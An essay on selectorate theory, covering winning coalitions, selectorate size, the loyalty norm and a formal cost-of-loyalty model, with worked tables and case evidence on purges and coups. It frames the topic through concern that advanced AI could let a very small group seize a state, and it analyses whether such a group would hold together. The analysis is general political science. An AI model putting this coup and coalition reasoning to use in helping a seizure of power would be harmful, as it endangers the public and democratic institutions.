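# Selectorate theory and the loyalty of very small winning coalitions

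## Why a small ruling group might split or stay loyal, and how to count its members

Selectorate theory is a political science theory about how rulers keep power. Bruce Bueno de Mesquita, James Morrow, Randolph Siverson and Alastair Smith developed it around 2000 and published the full version in their 2003 book, *The Logic of Political Survival*. They describe each government by how many supporters the ruler needs and how many people could serve as supporters, rather than classifying it as a democracy, monarchy or dictatorship. They argue that rulers are safest when they need few supporters and have many candidates to choose from.

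The four had ordinary governments in mind, but their prediction also applies to a newer worry. The research organisation Forethought argues in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that AI more capable than top human experts could let a very small group, or even one person, seize control of a state, including an established democracy. For at least some groups, selectorate theory gives a reason to doubt the reassuring idea that the members would soon turn on one another. Whether a group is likely to stay loyal depends on how many people's support the leader needs and how many others could replace them, and both are easy to miscount.

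### The argument that a small group will split

Call the reassuring reply the fragmentation argument. Spelled out, it goes like this:

1. A few people jointly hold a great prize, such as control of a state.
2. No court stands above them that could enforce their bargain about how to share it.
3. Each of them can gain by removing some of the others, and knows that the others can too.
4. So the group breaks up, either before it has secured power or soon afterwards.

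Members of a very small group have more to gain from getting rid of one another. If three partners share the prize equally and two of them get rid of the third, each survivor's share rises from a third to a half. In a group of a hundred, getting rid of one member raises everyone else's share by only about one per cent, which hardly justifies a violent fight.

*The Politics of Authoritarian Rule* (Svolik, 2012) argues that two conditions shape the rest of authoritarian politics: no court or other independent authority can enforce agreements among a dictator, his allies and the agents who carry out repression, and they ultimately settle their quarrels by violence. Svolik opens with Aristotle's remark that oligarchies are in danger from "the oligarchs falling out among themselves" as well as from the people. He identifies 303 authoritarian leaders who lost power by nonconstitutional means between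 1946 and 2008 and whose manner of removal he could clearly establish. Regime insiders removed 205 of them, popular uprisings removed 32, and foreign intervention removed 16. Another 30 stepped down under public pressure to democratise, and 20 were assassinated.

Svolik's figure of 205 comes from a count of only those rulers who fell irregularly, so a dictator who died naturally in office after forty years is not in it. The figure shows where the danger comes from when a dictator falls by force, but not how often a small ruling group breaks up in a given year. A ruling group can also survive the fall of its ruler. Leonid Brezhnev removed Nikita Khrushchev in 1964, one of Svolik's examples, and the Soviet leadership stayed in power for decades afterward.

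Members of a ruling group may also want to remove a partner but be unable to. *The Political Economics of Non-democracy* (Egorov and Sonin 2026), a survey of the field, draws on work by Newson and Trebbi, who argue that many nondemocratic regimes rest on a balance between factions that cannot defeat each other. In such a regime, everyone may have a motive to remove a partner but lack the means. A member who wants to do so needs help from other partners or from the people under them, and selectorate theory is about those helpers.

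### The argument that it will stay loyal

Suppose a rival offers one of these helpers, who already lives well by supporting the ruler, more to switch sides. The immediate offer may be very good, since the rival can promise to spend the whole treasury on the people who bring him to power. But once he rules, he no longer needs those particular people and can fill his circle from everyone else who qualifies. The fewer supporters he needs and the more candidates he has, the less likely she is to keep her place. She can't take him to court for breaking his promise, so she stays with the present ruler, even for less than the rival is offering.

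The fragmentation argument rests on the lack of a court to enforce the bargain among the partners, but that lack also makes plotters' bargains with each other unenforceable.

(Why should she trust the present ruler's promises any more than the rival's? Bueno de Mesquita, Morrow and colleagues (2002), in *Political Institutions, Policy Choice and the Survival of Leaders*, answer with an assumption about "affinity", by which they mean anything from personal friendship to ideological closeness. Everyone knows who has an affinity for the present ruler, who has already built a circle out of those people. Nobody learns who has an affinity for the rival until he is in office. That is a large thing to assume, and a good deal of the theory's force depends on it.)

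The selectorate is everyone who has some say in choosing the ruler and could join the ruler's group of supporters; S is their number. The winning coalition is the set of supporters a ruler must keep to stay in power, and W is the smallest number that suffices. An insider is a member of the winning coalition. A challenger is a rival who tries to replace the ruler by winning over insiders and others in the selectorate. To take power in the 2002 model, the challenger must both pull the ruler's support below W and assemble at least W supporters of his own.

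Rulers reward supporters with a mixture of private and public goods. Private goods, such as money, monopolies and posts, go only to insiders. Public goods, such as defence or the rule of law, benefit everyone in the country. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues give the example of a ruler with $1,000, which would buy a public good worth $20 to each person. If there are ten insiders, the ruler can instead give each of them up to $100 in private goods, which they prefer. If there are a hundred, each would get at most $10, so they prefer the public good. An insider in the smaller group therefore has much more to lose by being excluded from it.

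The loyalty norm is the tendency of insiders to stay with the ruler because a successor might drop them. Its strength depends on W/S, which in the basic model is the chance that an insider who helps a challenger into power will have a place in the new coalition. The risk of exclusion is 1 − W/S.

A low W/S ratio means strong loyalty, though it is easy to get this backwards. Suppose a ruler needs ten insiders. If a thousand people could serve, W/S is 0.01, so a defector has a one in a hundred chance of staying in and will want an enormous payment up front. If only twenty could serve, W/S is 0.5 and her chance is one in two. At one point in their 2002 paper, Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues mistakenly give the risk of exclusion as W/S, though their later discussion has it as 1 − W/S. Some summaries also call the ratio itself the "loyalty norm", so that a loyalty norm near zero means strong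 loyalty.

Both of those rulers have ten insiders, so the size of a ruling group is not enough to predict its loyalty.

### Counting the people who matter

An analyst can find W by asking whose combined withdrawal would bring the ruler down, starting with everyone who controls something the ruler can't do without, such as troops, money, votes or the police. The analyst can overlook people who habitually obey. In December 1989, as Svolik recounts, the Romanian dictator Nicolae Ceauşescu ordered his security forces to disperse a hostile crowd. Protests then spread across the country, the army refused to go on using force, and within three days he was under arrest. An observer in calmer years might have left the army off the list because it had always obeyed.

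The count then excludes anyone the ruler could spare. If ten commanders have troops near the capital and any six of them could hold it, W is six, even if the ruler pays all ten. Five would have to defect before fewer than six remained loyal. The count also excludes the ruler, because the model treats the ruler and challenger as separate from the selectorate. If three people, including their leader, seized power together and needed nobody else, W would be two. They usually do need others, so the number of original plotters is a poor estimate of W. Forethought points out that even dictators today depend on soldiers, civil servants and a broad workforce.

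The count should also exclude people whose support someone else controls. If a regiment will follow its colonel anywhere, only the colonel counts, but soldiers who might refuse should be counted too. Bueno de Mesquita, Morrow and colleagues (2001), in *Political Competition and Economic Growth*, make the same correction for India, where in many constituencies a local patron can deliver a bloc of votes. A prime minister there needs the support of these patrons, who are far fewer than the huge coalition of voters that seems to be required.

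S should include only people who could really fill the insiders' places. A list of eligible voters is easy to look up, but it may not match that group. In a talk transcribed in Growth Lab's *#DevTalks* (2022), Bueno de Mesquita calls the people with at least a legal say in choosing the leader the "nominal selectorate". His examples are voting citizens, a company's shareholders and the Saudi royal family. Under the 2003 book's definition, quoted by Gallagher and Hanson (2013) in *Authoritarian Survival, Resilience, and the Selectorate Theory*, a legal say is not enough. Members of the selectorate must have the characteristics needed to choose the leadership and also those "necessary for gaining access to private benefits". These may include lineage, special skill, wealth, gender or age.

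A practical way to count the selectorate (S) is to go through the coalition's positions one by one and list everyone who could fill each. The list would include anyone who could take over the presidential guard next week and have the guard obey, and anyone who could run the interior ministry or the state oil company. It should also include the present insiders, since a new ruler might keep them. If five insiders keep the ruler in power and twenty outsiders could do their jobs, S is 25 and W/S is 0.2.

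The theory is roughest where some coalition members are harder to replace than others. If twenty officers could command the guard but only two people understand the central bank, the banker can change sides with far less fear than the guard commander, and a single ratio for both hides this difference. Gallagher and Hanson object that the model treats insiders as fully interchangeable with members of the selectorate outside the coalition. According to *Power Tool or Dull Blade?*, an article on the theory's use for autocracies, the concepts of selectorate and winning coalition are of doubtful use where formal institutions for political transitions are absent or do not matter. This is likely to be the case just after a seizure of power. It makes sense to count the selectorate (S) twice, once as narrowly and once as widely as the facts allow, and see whether the verdict on loyalty changes.

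### Four regimes

A military junta has few insiders and few replacements. The lecture slides *Institutions, Incentives, and Power* identify its selectorate as the officers and its winning coalition as some critical group of generals and colonels. Suppose five commanders keep the junta in power and twelve officers in the country have troops who would follow them. W/S is then about 0.42, and the loyalty norm is weak. A lieutenant can't replace one of these commanders because he can't bring a division over to a challenger. Counting every lieutenant would push S into the thousands and make the loyalty norm look strong when it is weak.

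In a hereditary monarchy, birth and rank limit who belongs to the selectorate. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues use the example of England in April 1199, when Richard I died and there were three candidates for the throne. The choice belonged to 197 barons and the pope, so the selectorate (S) was 198. If a bare majority had been enough, the winning coalition (W) would have been 100 and W/S just over a half. No claimant could have replaced a disloyal baron from the enormous peasantry, because peasants had no castles or knights. In their 2001 essay, they group monarchies with juntas as systems with a small coalition, a small selectorate and a weak loyalty norm. They add that insiders would prefer such a system to an autocracy with a large selectorate, while a ruler bent on staying in office would prefer the large selectorate because it provides more replacements for insiders.

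The one-party state with rigged elections is where the usual mistake happens, and the founders of the theory have not been consistent about it. In the 2001 essay they put nearly the entire Soviet electorate into S, on the ground that just about any citizen had a chance, however tiny, of rising to prominence. In the 2002 paper S in an autocracy consists of those whose positions, such as military rank or party membership, let them aspire to make and break leaders. The lecture slides likewise take the party members as S and the central committee as the winning coalition. How much turns on the choice is plain from some invented but not outlandish numbers, with W fixed at 200:

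| Who counts as a possible replacement | S | A defector's chance of keeping a place (W/S) |
|---|---|---|
| Every adult citizen | 100,000,000 | 1 in 500,000 |
| Every party member | 10,000,000 | 1 in 50,000 |
| Officials who could take over a top post now | 3,000 | 1 in 15 |

On either of the wide counts, defection is madness. On the narrow one it is a long shot that a frightened or ambitious official might take for a big enough reward. The narrow count fits the procedure above, because a challenger who has to secure the ministries and the army this month can't staff them with tractor drivers. It also sits better with 1964. If nearly the whole Soviet electorate had really stood ready to replace the men around Khrushchev, the theory would make him almost immovable, and they removed him. (One case proves little, but the wide count has no easy way of accounting for it.)

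The wide count has some merit over a longer period. A party that recruits from every class will, in twenty years, have far more people fit for high office than an aristocracy has. A ruler who has time to train and promote newcomers can enlarge the pool of usable replacements, but holding an election does not enlarge it. Saddam Hussein's Iraq had universal adult suffrage, but according to Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, the Republican Guard and his kinsmen from the Takriti clan kept him in power. If a post near the top required kinship with Saddam, the millions of voters who were not his kin were no threat to the person holding it.

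In a democracy, by contrast, the electorate is the right count for S, because a leader needs votes and one citizen's vote is as good as another's. Bill Clinton won in 1992 with about 43 per cent of the vote. According to the 2001 essay, his winning coalition was either all of those voters or only enough of them to pass the 38 per cent who backed George Bush. Taking the lower figure, W/S is about 0.38. The loyalty norm is weak, and a Clinton voter would have lost little by switching anyway, since so many people shared the private goods.

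### What it means for a small group to last

The question whether a small ruling group would last can mean that the ruler stays in power, that the insiders do not defect, or that individual insiders keep their places. People often slide from one to another, and the three can come apart. Joseph Stalin began as first among equals, gathered power at his allies' expense and ruled until a stroke killed him. He lasted; many of the men around him did not. In the China that Svolik described in 2012, top leaders came and went by regular procedure while the party kept control, so there the group outlived its rulers. (Egorov and Sonin note that the government has since eliminated restrictions on the paramount leader's power.)

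The 2002 model can't by itself explain why some rulers last longer than others, because its incumbent always survives, whatever the values of W and S. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues speculate that rulers with a small coalition and a large selectorate last longer because they keep more money unspent and can use it to hold on to supporters in a crisis.

The 2002 model assumes that individual insiders keep their places, because the ruler knows from the start who the natural supporters are. In the Growth Lab talk, Bueno de Mesquita describes a harsher case, in which the ruler gradually learns whom to trust and reshuffles the coalition along the way. Insiders who seem unreliable lose their places, and some are sent to prison camps. Those who remain after several reshuffles can expect to stay, so the ruler can spend less to keep them loyal.

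A purge may well provoke a coup, but a ruler who removes partners one at a time while the rest stay loyal is still in control. A country that hoped its new rulers would split is no better off just because there are fewer of them. Proponents of the fragmentation argument tend to overlook this and treat every purge as a sign of collapse.

Selectorate theory most directly addresses whether insiders defect. An insider weighs a certain place today against a challenger's offer and the odds of keeping a place under him. Outside the model, this comparison need not always favour the ruler. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith (2022), in *Institutional Change as a Response to Unrealized Threats*, allow that disloyal insiders may mount a coup, and argue that leaders who fear one "autocratize" to reduce the threat. A ruler who gives an insider too little can lose that insider's loyalty even when W/S is very low.

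## Working out what loyalty costs a ruler

The least a ruler can pay an insider without losing her support depends on what a challenger could offer her. In their 2002 paper, Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues model this as a repeated game between a ruler, a challenger and the selectorate. The cost of loyalty is the least the ruler must spend each period so that no insider gains by switching sides. If insiders are fairly patient and many people could replace them, this cost is about a tenth of the budget, whether the ruler has ten insiders or a thousand.

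### One round of the game

The government has the same budget, R, in every period. Each period goes as follows:

1. The ruler names a group of supporters and announces how much of R will go on public goods and how much each supporter will get in private goods. The ruler keeps the rest.
2. The challenger sees this offer, names a group of his own and makes a rival offer, also out of R.
3. All the members of the selectorate choose between the two at the same moment.
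4. The winner carries out his offer for that period. If the challenger has lost, he drops out for good and a new one turns up next period. If he has won, he becomes the ruler and faces challengers in his turn.

The challenger wins only if fewer than W of the ruler's supporters stay and at least W people in his own group choose him.

An insider whom the challenger approaches can therefore count on one payment if he wins, because the winner always keeps his promise for the current period. Nothing binds him after that, and whether she still has a place next period depends on her affinity for him. The model ranks every member of the selectorate by affinity for the ruler, and a ruler prefers the W most attached people because they are very slightly cheaper to keep. The challenger's ranking stays hidden until he is in office, and every possible order is equally likely, so her chance of a place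 is W/S.

(It is strange that an insider should not know how much she likes the challenger until he is in power. In later versions of the theory the new ruler finds out whom he likes, which is easier to believe and gives the same odds.)

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues let the affinities shrink towards zero, so that they never outweigh money and only determine whom a ruler picks.

The model rules out the possibility that a challenger would promise to keep her and then do so to protect his reputation. Strategies can depend only on the present state, meaning the current ruler's list, and not on what anyone did in the past, so nobody can later punish a new ruler for dropping the people who helped him. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues make this restriction because repeated games usually have a great many equilibria once players can respond to history. But it also removes the one thing that might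 make a challenger's long-term promises believable. A man who expects to rule for thirty years and to need new allies may well care how he is seen to have treated the old ones.

### The insider who decides the contest

An equilibrium is a set of strategies in which no player can gain by changing only their own. When W is at most (S + 1)/2, the game has what Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues call a "holding equilibrium", in which the ruler survives by holding on to every insider.

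The ruler picks exactly W supporters. A spare would cost money and add no safety, because the challenger must recruit W people anyway and can include one more of the ruler's supporters among them. In this model, a ruler who pays ten commanders when any six would do wastes four salaries. But a ruler with no spares falls if one insider defects and the challenger fills the rest of his own coalition. The challenger therefore tries to recruit the least attached insider and W − 1 outsiders, who are easy to recruit because they get no private goods from the ruler.

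The challenger offers to spend all of R on this group. He is willing to do so because he gets nothing if he loses, and if he wins, he can cut spending to the present ruler's level next period. The insider also knows that he can make this cut.

Her choice depends on how much she cares about the future. The discount factor, δ, is the value today of a reward of 1 next period, and it lies between 0 and 1. With δ = 0.9, a payment of 1 in every period, starting now, is worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10. In general, the sum is 1/(1 − δ).

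Let m be what the ruler spends each period. Write v(m) for what an insider gets when a ruler spends m on W insiders in the way they like best, and u(m) for what an outsider gets from the same spending, which is only the public goods. With affinities too small to matter, the insider is exactly indifferent when

v(m)/(1 − δ) = v(R) + [δ/(1 − δ)] × [(W/S) × v(m) + (1 − W/S) × u(m)]

The left side is the value to a coalition member of staying with the ruler, which is v(m) now and in every later period. The right side is the value of defecting to the challenger. She gets one very good period, v(R), and after that is an insider with probability W/S and an outsider otherwise. The ruler spends just enough to make the two sides equal. The member then stays, because the ruler could still offer more and the challenger could not.

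In the model, the ruler does not gain from replacing an insider with an outsider, a way of cheating the insiders much like the challenger's. Everybody expects the ruler to go back to the old circle next period, so the newcomer expects no future pay and will take the challenger's windfall unless the ruler matches it. Since all insiders get equal pay, matching it would take at least the whole budget.

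This job security is unusual because it comes from what people expect and hardly at all from the ruler's preferences. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues show that when affinities are negligible, any set of W people can form the circle in equilibrium, provided the ruler chooses the same set every time. For ten insiders out of twenty people, there are 184,756 such sets. If people came to expect a different set, nothing would protect the old insiders.

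When W is more than (S + 1)/2, the ruler can survive with fewer than W supporters. A challenger needs W people, so the ruler only has to keep S − W + 1 from joining him. If a challenger needs ten of the twelve people who matter, three loyal ones can block him. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues call this the blocking equilibrium and think such systems are rare. The effects of W and S are reversed in it, so it is worth checking whether W exceeds (S + 1)/2 before using any of the results below. It does in a tiny junta where nearly everyone's consent is necessary.

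### What the ruler has to pay

The condition becomes much simpler if the ruler hands out only private goods and insiders value money in proportion to its amount. The 2002 paper keeps both kinds of goods, but for a very small coalition leaving out the public ones is a fair approximation, since private goods are so cheap to provide when few people share them. An insider then gets m/W and an outsider gets nothing. Put these into the condition, multiply through by W(1 − δ), and it becomes

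m = (1 − δ)R + δ(W/S)m

The first term pays the insiders for passing up the windfall, spread over all the periods in which they stay loyal. The second pays them for passing up their chance of a place under the new ruler. Solving for m gives the cost of loyalty:

m = R(1 − δ)/(1 − δW/S)

W appears only in the ratio W/S because two effects cancel exactly. A ruler with fewer insiders has fewer people to pay, but the challenger also shares his windfall among fewer people and can offer each of them more.

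With a budget of 1,000 and δ = 0.9, the formula gives these amounts per period:

| Insiders (W) | Selectorate (S) | Total cost of loyalty | Each insider gets | The ruler keeps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1,000,000 | 100.1 | 0.1 | 899.9 |
| 10 | 1,000,000 | 100.0 | 10 | 900.0 |
| 10 | 20 | 181.8 | 18.2 | 818.2 |

The last row is easy to check by hand. An insider who stays gets 18.2 a period, worth about 182 today. If she defects, she gets 100 at once, her tenth of the whole budget, plus an even chance of 18.2 a period from the next period on, worth about 82 today. Defecting is therefore also worth about 182.

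In the first two rows, cutting the coalition from a thousand people to ten makes each insider a hundred times richer but saves the ruler surprisingly little, about a tenth of one unit. When W/S is near zero, a defector is already almost certain to lose her place, so shrinking the coalition further adds little to her risk. The ruler must still match the windfall, which costs (1 − δ)R, and no change in W or S can push the total below that. When W is one hundredth of S, the cost is already within one per cent of this floor.

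This makes the dispute over who belongs to the selectorate of a one-party state somewhat less important. For a coalition of 200 insiders, loyalty costs 106.4 if only 3,000 officials could really replace them, and just over 100 if all ten million party members could. The narrower count raises a defector's chance of keeping her place from 1 in 50,000 to 1 in 15, but it raises the ruler's cost by only six per cent. Counting S carefully matters much more for a group like the junta with five necessary commanders and only twelve candidates, where loyalty costs 160, or 32 for each commander.

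Loyalty costs the ruler far less in a simpler version of the theory, given in the lecture slides *Institutions, Incentives, and Power*. The game lasts for one period, and a defector has only a W/S chance of getting any private goods from the challenger. If all spending goes on private goods, the ruler needs to spend only (W/S)R, which falls to zero as W/S does. With ten insiders and a selectorate of a million, that is 0.01 units in total, compared with 100 in the 2002 model.

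The gap between the two figures depends on whether the challenger can pay her for certain when she defects. If he can hand over cash, or let her troops loot the central bank on the night of the coup, the 2002 figure is the better guide. If she has to take even the first payment on trust, the true cost lies between the two. For example, if she expects to receive only half of what he promises for the first period, the floor drops from 100 to 50.

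Diminishing returns also bring the cost down. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith (2008), in *Political Survival and Endogenous Institutional Change*, use the same loyalty condition but value goods by their square root, so that a payment four times as large is worth only twice as much. With private goods alone, this squares the fraction by which the formula multiplies R. The floor falls from 100 to 10, and ten insiders out of twenty cost about 33 rather than 182. A single huge payment is less tempting to someone who can't enjoy it all at once. (If she can bank it abroad and live on it for decades, the original formula describes her better.)

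All these versions leave the ruler with most of the money. With ten insiders and a selectorate of a million, the ruler keeps ninety times what an insider gets, so an insider might reasonably want the ruler's job rather than higher pay in her own. The insiders in the model do not have this motive. Zeilberger (2024), in *The Logic of Political Survival Revisited*, distinguishes taking the ruler's job from backing someone else for it and, following the original theory, studies only the second. The model has a challenger in every period, but he always comes from outside the coalition. If an insider who makes her own bid needs helpers, and they are replaceable, they face the calculation above. If she needs no helpers, the cost of loyalty does not affect whether she will try.

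### Why patience helps the ruler

The discount factor can change the cost of loyalty much more than the size of the selectorate does. For the ruler with ten insiders and a selectorate of a million, loyalty costs 500, half the budget, at δ = 0.5. It costs 100 at δ = 0.9 and only 10 at δ = 0.99. With a selectorate of twenty, it costs 667, 182 and 20 at the same discount factors.

A challenger can offer an insider a single large payment, while the ruler can offer her a safe income later on. The more she values that future income, the less the ruler has to pay her now. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues point out that this differs from much of the literature on cooperation, where patience usually helps people sustain mutually useful bargains. Here patient insiders end up poorer, but they are also easier to keep, so in both cases patience helps a ruling group hold together.

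The theory offers no way of choosing δ for a given group of generals. The founders' 2002 paper uses 0.9 in its numerical example, while Zeilberger, reusing numbers from the 2008 paper, has 0.55. Both values are illustrations, but lowering δ from 0.9 to 0.55 raises the floor from 100 to 450. The length of a period is also open. A period is the time whose revenue a challenger can promise all at once, which might be a month, or several years if he can borrow against oil.

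Danger makes even naturally prudent people impatient in this sense. Suppose insiders have a δ of 0.9 but see only an even chance that any ruler will still be handing out rewards next period, perhaps because a foreign army is approaching. Future rewards from the ruler and the challenger are both worth half as much to them, so they behave as if δ were 0.45, and the floor rises to 550. A ruler with a very low W/S can then be in serious trouble, because insiders have less fear of losing a place in the coalition that may not exist next period anyway.

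### What the insiders would change

Insiders may be able to influence W and S by pushing for a smaller winning coalition or stopping outsiders from qualifying for it. Their interests only partly match the ruler's.

In a selectorate of twenty with ten insiders, the ruler pays each insider 18.2. If the ruler needed only five, those five would get 25.8 each, and the ruler's total bill would fall from 182 to 129. The ruler and the remaining insiders would both gain at the expense of the five who were dropped. In the private-goods formula, for any δ below 1, every cut in W raises the income of each remaining insider, as long as W started at no more than half of S.

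This is a cut in W, the number of people whose support the ruler needs. A purge that only creates vacancies does not reduce W or raise anybody's share. If a ruler shoots the commander of the capital garrison and somebody else has to command it, W is the same as before. W falls only when the ruler finds a way to do without the post, for example by merging two commands.

When the model includes public goods, Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' plot for a selectorate of 1,000 shows insiders' welfare first falling and then rising as the coalition grows. Welfare falls at first because more people share the private goods, and rises later because a bigger coalition weakens loyalty and forces the ruler to spend more. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith conclude in their 2022 paper that insiders do worst in medium-sized coalitions. Members of such a coalition might support a purge, if they expect to survive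 it, or might support opening up the regime.

A very small coalition is on the falling part of the curve, so its members have no financial reason to share power a little more widely and some reason to want colleagues removed. The fragmentation argument is right about that motive. But the ruler has the same motive, and the members who survive a cut in W are better paid than before, so removing colleagues can leave the ruler and a smaller circle firmly in power.

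Insiders and ruler fall out over the selectorate. Keep ten insiders and let S grow:

| Selectorate (S) | Each of ten insiders gets |
|---|---|
| 20 | 18.2 |
| 100 | 11.0 |
| 1,000 | 10.1 |
| 1,000,000 | 10.0 |

Every additional person who could do an insider's job makes her easier to replace, so the ruler can pay her less to stay loyal. She would therefore want to block the promotion of able deputies, restrict entry to the officer corps or insist on noble birth, while the ruler would want the deputies trained. Going from twenty candidates to a hundred saves the ruler about 72 units a period, and going from a hundred to a million saves only about another 10, so having ten qualified people for every post is nearly as good for the ruler as having a whole nation of them.

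### From spare money to a long reign

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues prove that, in the holding equilibrium, the ruler's spending rises with W and R and falls as S or δ rises. They prove nothing about tenure in this equilibrium, where a ruler who has to pay 182 is exactly as safe as one who has to pay 100.

Their suggestion that spare money helps a ruler through a crisis is plausible, but it is an added assumption, because the game has neither crises nor savings. Each period starts with the same R, and what the ruler kept in the last period has no effect on what happens next.

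A hoard may even endanger a ruler. Suppose the ruler with ten insiders and a selectorate of a million has saved 900, and any successor would inherit it. The challenger can now offer 1,900 instead of 1,000, which raises the cost of loyalty from 100 to 190. Savings are safest for a ruler when a successor can't seize them, for example if they are in foreign accounts that only the ruler can open. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith's 2008 paper does not settle the matter. They call discretionary resources "a convenient metric of leader survival", but they too study equilibria in which the ruler survives in every period.

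*Political Loyalty and Leader Health* (Bueno de Mesquita and Smith, 2018) adds a random shock, such as a recession or a lost war, to what insiders get from staying, so that a ruler can fall. The ruler survives if the insiders' current payment, the shock, and the value of the safer future place they get by staying add up to at least the challenger's windfall.

Suppose, using the numbers from the first table, that the ruler responds to a crisis by spending the entire 1,000. This matches the challenger's windfall, and insiders still have a safer future with the ruler. If later spending returns to normal, that safer future is worth 90 to each of ten insiders in a selectorate of a million but only 0.9 to each of a thousand insiders, for a total of about 900 in both cases.

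Whether a smaller coalition is sturdier depends on the kind of crisis. If a crisis does a fixed amount of harm to each insider who stays, for instance because foreign governments freeze their accounts, each of ten insiders can absorb a hundred times as much harm as each of a thousand. If it does a fixed amount of harm in total, split among the insiders, their number makes no difference. The claim that small coalitions last longer therefore holds only if a fair number of crises are of the first kind, which is an empirical judgement, not a theorem.

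The same advantage disappears when insiders expect the ruler to die soon, because a successor will then reshuffle the inner circle whether or not they defect. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith cite the Shah of Iran in 1979 and Ferdinand Marcos of the Philippines in 1986, who were both chronically ill when their supporters failed to defend them against mass movements.

Spare money and long tenure may also go together without one causing the other. *Political Life Cycles* (Melnick, Smith and Bueno de Mesquita, 2026) formally models the gradual reshuffling that Bueno de Mesquita described in his talk. As the remaining insiders feel safer, the ruler spends less on them yet becomes more likely to survive. In this model, a full treasury is a sign that insiders are secure, and seizing or freezing it would not necessarily bring the ruler down.

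### Assumptions that need testing

The figures above rest on four assumptions that a real ruling group may not satisfy:

1. **Insiders have equal weight.** Each does the same damage by leaving, and all get the same pay. A guard commander whom nobody else can replace could demand much more than a tenth of the insiders' money, and a successor would have good reason to keep her.
2. **A successor may exclude the people who helped him.** The formula gives a defector a W/S chance of staying in. If she could be sure of her place, the ruler would have to spend the whole of R to keep her.
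3. **The present ruler keeps known supporters.** Insiders in the 2002 model have no fear of a purge. If they are as unsure of the ruler as of the challenger, Zeilberger shows, the ruler again has to spend the whole budget.
4. **A challenger must assemble a full coalition of his own.** It is not enough for him to break up the ruler's group. Plotters who can remove a ruler first and look for supporters afterwards have an easier task, and in a group of two or three that may be all they need to do.

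## Testing what an insider risks by switching sides and by staying

In the basic model, a ruler can buy an insider's loyalty cheaply because a successor would probably drop her if she defected, while the present ruler would certainly keep her if she stayed. Neither assumption is safe for a real ruling group, and if both are wrong, loyalty can cost more than the ruler's whole budget.

### Would a successor drop her?

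Let q be the chance that an insider who defects keeps a place under the new ruler. The basic model sets q to W/S. *Formal Models of Nondemocratic Politics* (Gehlbach, Sonin and Svolik 2016) treats a new ruler's preferences among candidates as random, so neither helping him take power nor being competent improves anyone's chances. With ten places and a thousand candidates, a general who helped the coup succeed has a one in a hundred chance of a place, the same as an officer who took no part.

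The political scientist Jessica Weeks, in *Dictators at War and Peace* (2014), objects that elites in many dictatorships have their own power, seniority or skill. A new ruler may need these people as much as the old one did, so they often survive a change of ruler and have less reason to stay loyal to a failing one. This fits her wider argument that some autocrats face punishment at home for failures abroad, while others can survive almost any failure.

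The course notes *Checks and Balances* set out Weeks's four types of dictatorship. "Bosses" and "strongmen" hold power personally, bosses through civilians and strongmen through the military. Elites share power in "machines", which are civilian, and "juntas", which are military. On Weeks's reasoning, q should be higher in a machine or a junta, because a boss's ministers may have little to offer anyone else. The type is only a rough guide, though, since a general and a minister in the same regime may have quite different prospects under a new ruler. In a roundtable on Weeks's book at ISSF, a forum for scholars of international security, Downes argues that she pays too little attention to differences in civil-military relations, and points to Imperial Japan, Wilhelmine Germany and Nasser's Egypt.

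How much the objection matters depends on how high q is. Putting q in place of W/S in the cost formula gives m = R(1 − δ)/(1 − δq). With a budget of 1,000 and a discount factor of 0.9, the ruler has to spend:

| Chance that a successor keeps a defector (q) | Cost of loyalty |
|---|---|
| near 0 | 100 |
| 0.2 | 122 |
| 0.5 | 182 |
| 0.8 | 357 |
| 0.9 | 526 |
| 1 | 1,000 |

The cost of loyalty rises slowly at first, but at q = 0.8 it is more than three and a half times the minimum. The ruler then has 643 to spare instead of 900, which makes a crisis more dangerous. The ruler can still afford to outbid the challenger, as long as the present ruler would certainly keep the insider and a successor might not. Weeks's objection on its own therefore makes loyalty more expensive but not impossible.

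### What happens to ministers and officers when a ruler falls

Corda (2023), in *For things to remain the same, how many things have to change?*, measured how much cabinets changed after new leaders took over in 37 African countries between January 2000 and January 2022.

| How the new leader took over | Cabinet changes within 5 months | Within 36 months |
|---|---|---|
| By violence, as in a coup | 107% | 328% |
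| The opposition won an election | 93% | 209% |
| The ruling party's chosen successor won an election | 84% | 187% |
| The old leader resigned or died, and the same party stayed in power | 53% | 169% |

Corda calculates these figures by adding up dismissals, resignations and moves between ministries, then dividing by the size of the cabinet. A ministry that changes hands three times counts three times, so the figures are not the shares of ministers who lost their jobs. They still set a rough limit on how many old ministers could have left. If changes came to 53 per cent of the cabinet, at least about half of the old ministers must still have been there five months later. After a violent takeover the figure is above 100 per cent, so it sets no limit. Corda also reports an expectation among scholars that coup-makers clear out the old cabinet and that any senior ministers they keep are usually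 technocrats. That expectation supports Weeks's point about skill more than the point about seniority.

An insider who is thinking of switching sides needs to know specifically what happens to people who switched. Corda's averages combine them with people who stood by the old ruler to the end, and her two case studies suggest that outcomes for the two groups differ greatly.

In Zimbabwe, Robert Mugabe had ruled for 37 years when the security chief, Constantine Chiwenga, and other senior figures forced him to resign in November 2017, and Emmerson Mnangagwa took over. Chiwenga, who had done the most to bring about the change, became vice-president and defence minister. Mnangagwa also kept about half of Mugabe's loyalists in the wider executive, some in different posts, because he was still weak and needed them in provinces where he was unpopular. After winning the July 2018 election, he removed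 many of them. Chiwenga lost the defence ministry but kept the vice-presidency.

The loyalists had an even chance of a place, but many of those who got one kept it for only ten months. That chance was therefore worth less than it looked, because q in the formula is the chance of a lasting place.

In Ethiopia, the Amhara and Oromo wings of the ruling coalition pushed through a change of leader in 2018, and Abiy Ahmed became prime minister. Both wings gained from the change. The Tigray People's Liberation Front, which had dominated the coalition and whose allies held 77 per cent of the army's general and commander positions, lost out. Within two months Abiy had dismissed the army chief of staff and the intelligence chief, two of the Front's most powerful men, despite the seniority, skill and armed backing that ought to have made them hard to drop. Civil war with the Front broke out in November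 2020. Corda thinks that Abiy's haste contributed to it, though a comparison of two countries can't establish this. An insider's power can give a new ruler a reason to drop her, even though it also makes dropping her risky.

(Evidence of this kind probably overstates q. Insiders prefer to switch to challengers who they expect will keep them, so a challenger who would have dropped everyone is less likely to take power and leave a record.)

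### Will the present ruler keep her?

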